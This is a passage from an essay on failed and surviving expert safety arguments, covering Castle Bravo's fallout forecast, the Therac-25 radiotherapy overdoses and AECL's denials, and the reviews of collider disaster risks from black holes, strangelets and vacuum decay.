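The planners were much more confident that the neighbouring atolls would be safe. Fallout reached Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours, and the military had to evacuate them. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also covered a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryū Maru (Lucky Dragon No. 5). All 23 crew members had radiation sickness, and the chief radioman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The public outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

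Much of the planners' confidence came from one earlier test, in November 1952, when the United States exploded Mike, a 10.4-megaton device, at Eniwetok Atoll. Nobody knew what fallout from so large an explosion would do, so the military took everyone off Eniwetok beforehand and moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Afterwards monitors found surprisingly little radioactive material. The rest seemed to have dispersed into the upper atmosphere.

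The planners of the 1954 series concluded that the earlier fears had been unrealistic. Military budgets were also tighter, and the new policy was to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. At the midnight briefing before Bravo, the staff noted that some low-level winds might blow towards Rongelap, but expected no fallout to arrive because those winds were so slow.

The forecasters were probably right about those winds. A mushroom cloud from a bomb this size has a stem in the lower atmosphere and a huge head in the stratosphere, where most of the radioactive material goes. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the fallout on Rongelap and Rongerik came from the head, and that the forecasters did not adequately consider this source. Bravo exploded on an artificial islet on the reef, so it also threw up a lot of pulverised coral, whose larger particles fall back quickly.

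Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed the wind instead, saying it had failed to follow the forecast. The task force's weather officers objected because the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error.

The unexpected yield is also only a partial explanation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. Union, a later 7-megaton shot in the same series, produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. They accept that the extra energy made the fallout worse. A smaller explosion might have left the islanders with much lower doses, so the bad yield prediction probably contributed to the harm.

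An Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, claimed afterwards that simply scaling up the fallout from a surface test in Nevada would have shown the danger. Navy scientists had tried this months before, and their map put the inhabited atolls well clear of hazardous fallout. But the Nevada explosion was only 1.1 kilotons, in dry desert soil, and the planners had little faith in extrapolating from it to megaton explosions over wet coral. That was a good reason to distrust the map, and it should have made them slower to give up evacuation.

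### What protected one argument and not the other

LA-602 set a limit that allowed for several unknowns. Before 2024, it appeared that the Bravo designers had instead made an assumption about one reaction that nobody had properly measured. If Bates and Chadwick are right, that account of Bravo is wrong, and the fallout forecast is a better case to compare with LA-602.

In both cases the experts lacked a crucial measurement. Nobody knew how readily nitrogen fuses, so LA-602 assumed the worst and calculated whether the atmosphere could still ignite. A modest error in the fusion rate would not have let a real bomb ignite the atmosphere, because no real bomb could heat enough air to the temperature where the safety margin was thin. The Bravo planners didn't know how radioactive material spreads through the cloud from a megaton explosion or how quickly it falls. They relied on the reassuring interpretation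 of a single test, then gave up the precaution that would have protected the islanders if that interpretation was wrong.

The yield prediction falls somewhere in between. The designers' best estimate could err in either direction, and it was badly wrong. Their separate upper limit gave the aircraft crews a large enough safety margin, but nobody applied the same caution to the fallout.

In 1956, two years after Bravo, flights through the clouds of megaton surface explosions measured how radioactivity was distributed inside them. The head of the cloud was five to ten times as radioactive as the stem.

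## The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987: a radiation machine said to be unable to overdose patients

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, began selling in late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died at least partly as a result.

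Unlike the nuclear experts in earlier cases, who made their arguments before an accident, AECL kept making its argument between accidents, to hospitals that were reporting injured patients. No government held a full inquiry. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had little information about how AECL had written and checked its software.

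### One machine, two beams

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that produced a narrow beam of fast electrons and could use it in two ways. For tumours near the surface, magnets swept the electrons across the treatment area to reduce the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, the electrons hit a target that turned their energy into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of that beam that the X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as the electron mode.

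A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp that showed where the beam would land. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position.

If the machine produced the X-ray current while the turntable was in either of the other positions, nothing weakened the beam enough before it reached the patient. The beam was also so intense that it saturated the instruments that measured the dose. They gave a low reading, so the operator's screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation.

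AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. Both were computerized versions of older machines and kept those machines' interlocks, devices that physically block the beam when something is out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and reusing some Therac-20 routines.

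### The 1983 safety analysis

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances. They explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors from the analysis.

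The tree still had boxes for computer errors. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Both may have been reasonable for random hardware faults, but the boxes weren't labeled as covering only those faults. Anyone who skipped the assumptions would have thought the numbers covered every cause of a wrong selection, including programming mistakes.

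AECL had also tested the software less than the analysis implied. Its quality assurance manager later told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### The first three injuries

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a normal treatment delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 patients received far more than that, but over small areas. Estimates of their doses are rough because the dose varied enormously between machines when clinics recreated the faults.

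| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
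| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

The patient in Marietta felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that it could not. About two weeks after the treatment, Still saw a matching burn on the patient's back, as though the beam had gone through her.

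Still told the journalist Barbara Wade Rose that he had alerted colleagues and a professional organisation. According to Rose's *Fatal Dose* (1994), AECL then called to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. AECL later told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, that nobody had reported the incident before the patient's lawsuit reached the company in March 1986, though Still had asked "rather odd questions". The patient had filed the suit in 1985, and Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL managers must have known about it that November.

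In Hamilton the machine paused five times, and each time the screen indicated that the patient had received no dose. After each of the first four pauses the operator pressed "P", for "proceed". AECL accepted that this patient had received an overdose. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. They changed the system so that the computer could still determine the position if any one switch failed. In September 1985 AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or at least 100,000 times.

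AECL also told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. That is very hard to reconcile with its claim that repairing the switches had made the machine 100,000 times safer. If faulty switches had accounted for 90 per cent of the danger, even a perfect repair would have made the machine only ten times safer. For the repair to make it 100,000 times safer, the switches would have had to account for at least 99.999 per cent of the danger.

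A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor to check the turntable's position without relying on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, but AECL did not fit it. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate fault, so that operators could not continue the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could press "P" to continue from five to three.

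The next patient, in Yakima, developed a burn in parallel stripes on her hip. The hospital wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. On 24 February AECL answered that neither operator error nor "any malfunction of the Therac-25" could have caused the burn. It gave two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. AECL had known about the Hamilton patient since the previous summer. AECL may have meant only that nobody else had a striped burn, but the hospital staff understood that there had been no other incidents.

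Leveson's *Medical Devices*, a later account of the case, adds that AECL did not investigate the Yakima report and that its evidence against an overdose included the claimed 100,000-fold improvement. The hospital's physicist wrote afterwards that, given such an improvement, the staff did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. They looked for another explanation, and when they learned that the patient slept on a heating pad, they X-rayed it to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The wires did not match, and the staff recorded the cause as unknown.

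### Tyler and the eight-second error

The operator in Tyler was experienced and typed fast. On 21 March 1986 she entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e" for electrons. The screen showed that the machine was ready. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The manual did not explain the message. She pressed "P", and the beam struck the patient a second time as he was trying to get up. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

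Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, AECL staff also said they knew of no such accidents. They suggested that an electric shock was the cause, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine did not appear capable of giving one. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, Malfunction 54 appeared again, and a second patient received a fatal dose.

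Hager immediately took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them repeated the sequence for hours until the message appeared. They worked out that the fault occurred only when someone edited the settings quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. When he measured the beam, his instrument showed 804 rads, but he realised that it had saturated. After adjusting his method, he found a dose of more than 4,000 rads. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce the fault. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

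Leveson and Turner explain the error from a description that AECL gave the FDA. The software ran several routines at once, and they passed information to each other through shared variables. This is what went wrong:

1. The operator entered "x" and reached the bottom of the screen, so the program recorded that she had finished entering the prescription.
2. One routine set the beam for X-rays and began adjusting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
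3. The program was supposed to check for edits during those eight seconds. Because of a mistake in the code, it stopped checking after it had dealt with the first magnet.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
5. A different routine read the new setting and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam was still set for X-rays, and nothing compared the two.

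The screen showed the corrected prescription throughout. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition, because the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. Slow, careful testing is unlikely to trigger it, which probably explains why the engineers did not find it in their day of tests in March.

The older Therac-20 had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks stopped the beam from coming on, so the error was just a nuisance. The machine's good safety record was therefore evidence that the software was safe when combined with the interlocks, but AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without many of them.

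### Yakima again, and a counter that returned to zero

In a letter on 15 April 1986, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and on 2 May it declared the machine defective. In September AECL told the FDA that its planned corrections improved safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those in Tyler.

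Hospitals had not yet received the corrections when the second Yakima overdose occurred on 17 January 1987. The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back for treatment, and turned on the beam. The screen showed no dose, the machine paused, and he pressed "P". The patient developed the same kind of striped burn as the woman treated there a year earlier.

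AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it examined the software and found a different error there. A set-up routine ran several hundred times while the machine was being prepared, adding one to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. Because the variable could hold only numbers from 0 to 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one to it.

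Rose states that this error also caused the Hamilton overdose and the first one in Yakima. An FDA official thought it probably caused the one in Hamilton, but Leveson and Turner say that nobody can determine which errors caused the first three accidents. If the official was right, AECL's switch repair did not fix the cause of the Hamilton overdose.

### How each denial counted against the next report

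In June 1985, AECL's engineers believed that the event Still described could not happen, so the company did not treat his question as a report of an accident. It accepted that the Hamilton overdose had happened, but attributed it to a part that it then redesigned. By the following spring, it had told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, and Tyler that there had been no overdoses. By dismissing or explaining away the earlier reports, AECL helped make the machine's record look clean, which made each new report harder to believe.

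AECL's confidence also affected the people who might have noticed an overdose. The Tyler operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Malfunction messages were very common, and a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. It was reasonable for operators to make a habit of pressing "P" to proceed if they had learned to expect false alarms and believed the machine could not hurt anyone.

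AECL had some reason to doubt that the Therac-25 had overdosed patients. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before the first known overdose, the engineers could not reproduce the faults, and a burn can have many causes. Some of the false statements may have come from poor communication inside the company. FDA investigators found that AECL had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents, so some of the engineers in Tyler may not have known about the earlier ones. Leveson and Turner doubt that the company as a whole was unaware, since AECL had itself investigated the Hamilton accident. Hospitals at the time had no legal duty to report accidents to the manufacturer or the FDA, which made it less likely that anyone would connect them.

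A burn like the one in Marietta should have greatly reduced anyone's confidence in the safety analysis. Suppose an AECL manager was 99 per cent sure that the machine could not overdose a patient. Suppose also that a burn appearing just after treatment, with no other explanation, was a thousand times more likely if the machine could overdose patients. The odds that the analysis was right would then fall from 99:1 to about 1:10, and the manager should be only about 9 per cent sure of it. The factor of a thousand is only an illustration, but people can stay confident in an argument after evidence like this only if they use its conclusion to decide whether the evidence is real.

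Hager settled the matter by reproducing the failure at will. Few people who report an accident can do that, and the staff in Marietta and Yakima had looked for an explanation and found none.

### What changed afterwards

From February to August 1987 AECL, at the request of the American and Canadian authorities, advised hospitals not to use the machine for routine treatment. AECL's corrections now included the separate turntable sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in 1985, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain all the dangerous software errors had been found, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. This was a better argument than AECL's because it could be right even if the program still contained mistakes.

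AECL also repeated its safety analysis. Five years earlier, the company had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. *Safety Analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that this time AECL assumed one software failure every 10,000 hours for every type of failure. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible fault in a car the same failure rate. But AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant could not establish high confidence in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy selection, and the company added hardware interlocks for both.

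Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that some things had improved. Machines now routinely record what they do, which the Therac-25 didn't have enough memory to do. But engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software, and radiotherapy overdoses were still happening. She also thought regulators and engineers focused too much on coding mistakes. In most software accidents, she argued, unlike those of the Therac-25, the program does what its designers specified, but the specification is wrong.

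Leveson also wrote that in every software accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. Often the assessment ruled out exactly what later happened, and people kept believing it after the first warnings. Her three decades of experience give this account weight, but like an accident inquiry it covers only the failures, so it cannot show how often such assessments fail.

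As an alternative, she recommends the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing, and does not allow predicted probabilities. Before the Navy set up the programme in 1963, it lost a submarine about every three years on average. From then until 2017, it lost none that met the programme's requirements. The ban on probabilities may not be the reason, since the programme also imposed much stricter checks on how the Navy built and maintained its submarines.

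## Particle colliders: a dismissal that has held

Injuries to patients eventually disproved AECL's claims about the safety of the Therac-25. Physicists have made equally firm claims about the safety of particle colliders, which smash subatomic particles together at almost the speed of light, and nothing has disproved them.

Critics who feared that a particle collider could destroy the Earth worried mostly about two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, began operating in 2000 and collides heavy nuclei such as gold. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN runs near Geneva, started up in 2008. It mostly collides protons, and its designers aimed for seven times the collision energy of its nearest rival. As with the ignition of the atmosphere, experts examined the danger in advance and dismissed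 it.

### Black holes, strangelets and a new vacuum

A black hole is a region from which not even light can escape. Critics worried that a collision might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to make a microscopic one, which would settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter with a large share of strange quarks, which are heavier than the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. Theorists have speculated that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus and absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. The physicists who reviewed RHIC's safety knew of "no absolute barrier to the rapid growth of a dangerous strangelet", if one could exist.

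The last fear concerned empty space, which may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might push a tiny region into a lower state. That region would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### The RHIC reviews

Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists reviewed the collider's risks for Brookhaven in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999, revised 2000). They dismissed the risk of black holes because gravity between particles is so weak. They imagined all the energy of a collision packed into the smallest region it could occupy, calculated a ratio that reaches 1 when a black hole forms, and got 10⁻²². They called collisions in which gravity mattered "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

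For the vacuum they relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting each other for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC-like energies have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If none of the natural ones destroyed the vacuum, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about

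2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Nuclei as heavy as gold are rarer in cosmic rays, which weakens the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Most of the review dealt with strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough and have a negative charge, and a collision would have to produce one. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while collisions are extremely hot, so they compared making a strangelet in a collision to "producing an ice cube in a furnace". By one estimate, RHIC would need about 10⁴⁶ collisions to make one dangerous strangelet.

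Another argument that RHIC was safe relied on the Moon, which has not turned into strange matter despite about 2 × 10²² collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays caused these collisions because the Moon has no atmosphere to shield it and its surface contains iron.

This evidence had a gap, because a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would fly onwards at great speed and might break apart before it stopped. Collider beams meet head-on, so whatever they produce can be almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore used cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products move slowly. New stars would sweep up these strangelets and then convert to strange matter, in an event resembling a supernova. The rarity of supernovae gave an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the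 chance of a rapid disaster over RHIC's ten years of operation.

That limit also did not rule out a strangelet that survived long enough to do harm in a laboratory but decayed long before it reached a star. Dar and colleagues accepted that somebody could always invent a hypothesis to defeat such arguments, but concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Jaffe and colleagues, who relied mainly on theory, replied that the special assumptions needed to escape the limits did not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

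*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's safety report on the LHC, had better evidence because it could use RHIC's own results. The proportions of different particles matched those expected at a temperature of 1.6 trillion degrees, and strangelets should melt at tens of billions. Collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted the same pattern, which supported using iron on the Moon as a stand-in for gold. The LHC would be at least as hot and would spread the matter more thinly, so it should be even less likely to make a strangelet.

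### Why the Earth's survival could not rule out black holes

The RHIC review's 1999 argument that gravity was too weak for the collider to make black holes lasted two years. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that if space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed, gravity could be strong at very short distances and the LHC might make black holes. The legal scholar Eric Johnson writes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions of Frank Wilczek, one of the four reviewers. In a later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he calls the 1999 assurance "substantially mistaken". That is a little harsh, because the extra dimensions were speculative, but the weakness of gravity was no longer enough to rule out black holes.

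The replacement argument relied on cosmic rays. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which is about as many collisions as a hundred thousand LHC programmes would produce.

Speed was again the difficulty, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel at very nearly the speed of light and would have to stop inside the Earth to do any harm. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out what would happen to such a black hole. One with an electric charge would slow down like any other charged particle. The Earth could stop a charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, half the LHC's maximum collision energy, and the Sun could stop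 much heavier ones.

A black hole without a charge would interact only through gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would hit roughly one particle as it passed through the Earth, and the Sun could not stop it either. But some of the holes made by a collider might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to keep them. The Earth's survival therefore does not rule out neutral black holes that are harmless when cosmic rays make them and dangerous when a collider does.

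### Evaporation, charge and dense stars

Giddings and Mangano's case for safety begins with evaporation. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and microscopic ones should vanish almost at once. Nobody has observed this, and Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that are apparently invalid, though physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect black holes to decay, because anything will decay unless a conservation law forbids it. No such law forbids the decay of a black hole made from ordinary quarks, so it should fall apart into ordinary particles in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

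Suppose this is wrong and the holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because quarks have one. If they kept it, the Earth and the Sun would have stopped huge numbers of them over billions of years, and both are still here. A dangerous hole would therefore have to lose its charge, but the process that would remove it depends on much the same quantum effects as evaporation. If the theory is wrong and black holes don't evaporate, they would probably stay charged as well, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would then be good evidence of safety.

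Suppose, finally, that the holes are both stable and neutral. Giddings and Mangano then calculated how fast one could grow. The answer depends mostly on the distance at which the strong gravity of the extra dimensions gives way to ordinary gravity:

- If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do the Earth significant damage.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral hole, and astronomers can see some that are more than a billion years old.

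The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments covers every possible distance. With six dimensions of space and time, for example, a hole might consume the Earth within tens of thousands of years, but such holes would also have destroyed white dwarfs that still exist. With eight or more dimensions, the Earth would be safe for around 100 billion years.

Giddings and Mangano chose the pessimistic value wherever they were unsure, as LA-602 had done. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. Strong magnetic fields drain energy from cosmic rays before the rays reach a star's surface, so Giddings and Mangano looked for white dwarfs with weak fields. Neutron stars are even denser but have very strong fields. However, many orbit a companion star, and neutral black holes made in the companion could cross the neutron star's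 field unhindered.

### How small a risk has to be

In the first version of the RHIC review, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of disaster was below about one in 10,000 on the most cautious assumptions. The reviewers wrongly said this left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. In the revised version, they gave a limit of about one in 100,000 and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

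Kent later suggested how the mistake might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the chance of the Moon surviving would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would survive with probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a one in 10,000 chance of one.

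Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to get expected deaths. The RHIC review's revised limit allows for up to 60,000, and the limit from supernovae for up to 120. No government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British nuclear waste policy did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing around five people. The equivalent limit for killing everyone alive is 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and Kent argued that counting future generations could lower it to 10⁻²².

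Alvaro De Rujula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. The reviewers' better reply was that the limits only supplemented the theory. Kent thought this might be defensible but said it was not the case Brookhaven had publicised. He also stressed that a limit is not an estimate, and that the true risk may be exactly zero. But if the limit is the only reassurance offered, it is fair to ask whether people would accept a risk that large.

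Some people at the two laboratories considered comparing the risk from the colliders with the risk that a large asteroid will wipe out humanity, which is perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one.

### Whether to trust the reports

Ord and colleagues asked how likely the reports were to be wrong. Deriving the strangelet limit from supernovae took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the probability limit itself.

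"Probing the Improbable" rates Giddings and Mangano's paper more highly, because each argument in that paper takes over if the one before it fails, but does not treat it as the last word. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the LHC's safety case is unsound, and that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of disaster if the case is unsound would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had argued for such a figure. Giddings and Mangano's list of what a disaster would require provides part of an argument. Gravity would have to be strong at the LHC's energies, evaporation would have to fail, and black holes that did not evaporate would still have to lose their charge. All of this would still be required if the calculations about stars were wrong.

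Johnson noted that four of the five people who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, and that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the paper on which it relied. The reasons given for safety had also changed while the conclusion stayed the same. In 1999 the reason was that the collider's energies were too low to make black holes, and in 2003 it was that any black holes would evaporate. After a respected theorist questioned evaporation in 2004, CERN commissioned the work on dense stars. John Ellis, the 2008 report's first author, told Physics World in 2010 that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always answered the question.

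Johnson takes this as a sign that the research was aimed at a particular result. It could also mean that physicists had several good reasons and had published only some of them. The later work counts in their favour, because Giddings and Mangano exposed the weakness of the simple cosmic-ray argument before they repaired it.

The public statements are harder to defend. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety report strengthened this to "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the report as proof. In 2007 CERN's chief scientist, Jos Engelen, said that officials had instructions to call the probability zero, not very small. He explained that quantum mechanics also gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, and that the public would misunderstand a casual remark about such chances. His concern about the public was reasonable,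 but as Johnson says, the critics were describing a specific mechanism that physicists themselves had proposed, which is quite different from a pen falling through a table.

Mangano did put a number, 10⁻⁴⁰, on the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That figure assumes the model of the star is right, and the chance of an error in the model is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Accelerator builders make simple mistakes too. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded in a test because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the mistake.

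No court has weighed the evidence. *The Black Hole Case*, also by Johnson, reports that a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit against the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, and that CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. Because judges could not check the physics themselves, Johnson suggests that they ask how likely the underlying theory is to change, how error-prone the work is, and whether the experts are credulous or have a stake in the answer. Judges could also compare what experts say about their own experiment with what those experts say about other risks. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the LHC "essentially nonexistent", but blamed the financial crisis on experts who had ignored unlikely events.

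A judge can use these questions to decide how much weight to give an expert's word, but not to show that the expert is wrong. A judge who relied on them alone might stop a harmless experiment. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent proposed having a second team look for flaws in the safety case, which seems more useful.

### What survival can and cannot show

The Earth's survival through years of operation at both colliders is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a collider had destroyed the planet, nobody would be left to record it, so any observer will find a clean record whatever the risk was. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes the same point about natural disasters: people could face a large catastrophe tomorrow, but they cannot find traces of one that would have prevented their existence. A slow disaster could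 also be under way unnoticed, since a black hole might take thousands of years to grow. The colliders' measurements are better evidence than their safe operation, because RHIC's data could have contradicted the furnace model and did not.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, showed that arguments from cosmic rays are subject to a selection effect. Even if cosmic-ray collisions often destroyed planets, the only observers would be on planets that had escaped. They pointed this out five years after RHIC began running.

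To avoid this problem, they looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have not collapsed, and some stars are more than 10 billion years old. Giddings and Mangano's white dwarfs are also evidence of this kind.

A collapse of the vacuum needs a different approach, because it would arrive at the speed of light and nobody could see it happen elsewhere first. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose such collapses strike any given region about once every τ years on average. The share of regions that survive to time t is then e^(−t/τ), and the formation dates that observers find for their own planets follow

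(rate at which habitable planets form at time t) × e^(−t/τ)

If collapses were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the average time between collapses were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed this late would be below 0.1 per cent. So these disasters probably happen no more than about once in a billion years. The RHIC review suggested that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which puts the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

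Kent found an error in the first version of the paper, which had applied this reasoning to other disasters. The formula works only for a disaster that could prevent a planet from forming, such as a collapse of the vacuum. A strangelet could destroy only a planet that already exists, so the revised paper uses the formation date only for vacuum collapse. Kent also objected, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the RHIC review's most cautious assumptions support a factor of only 10, not 1,000, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Even the original, lower limit is a thousand times the risk that Kent thought consistent with British policy on radiation.

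All these arguments apply to particular machines. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They recalculated how many holes it would make and how many the Earth would trap, and considered new ways nature might already have produced such holes. They ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

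## How often these arguments fail, and at which step

The case against collider disasters has held so far, as has the case against igniting the atmosphere. Most of the other claims proved wrong:

| Claim | Kind | Outcome | Where it failed, or why it held |
|---|---|---|---|
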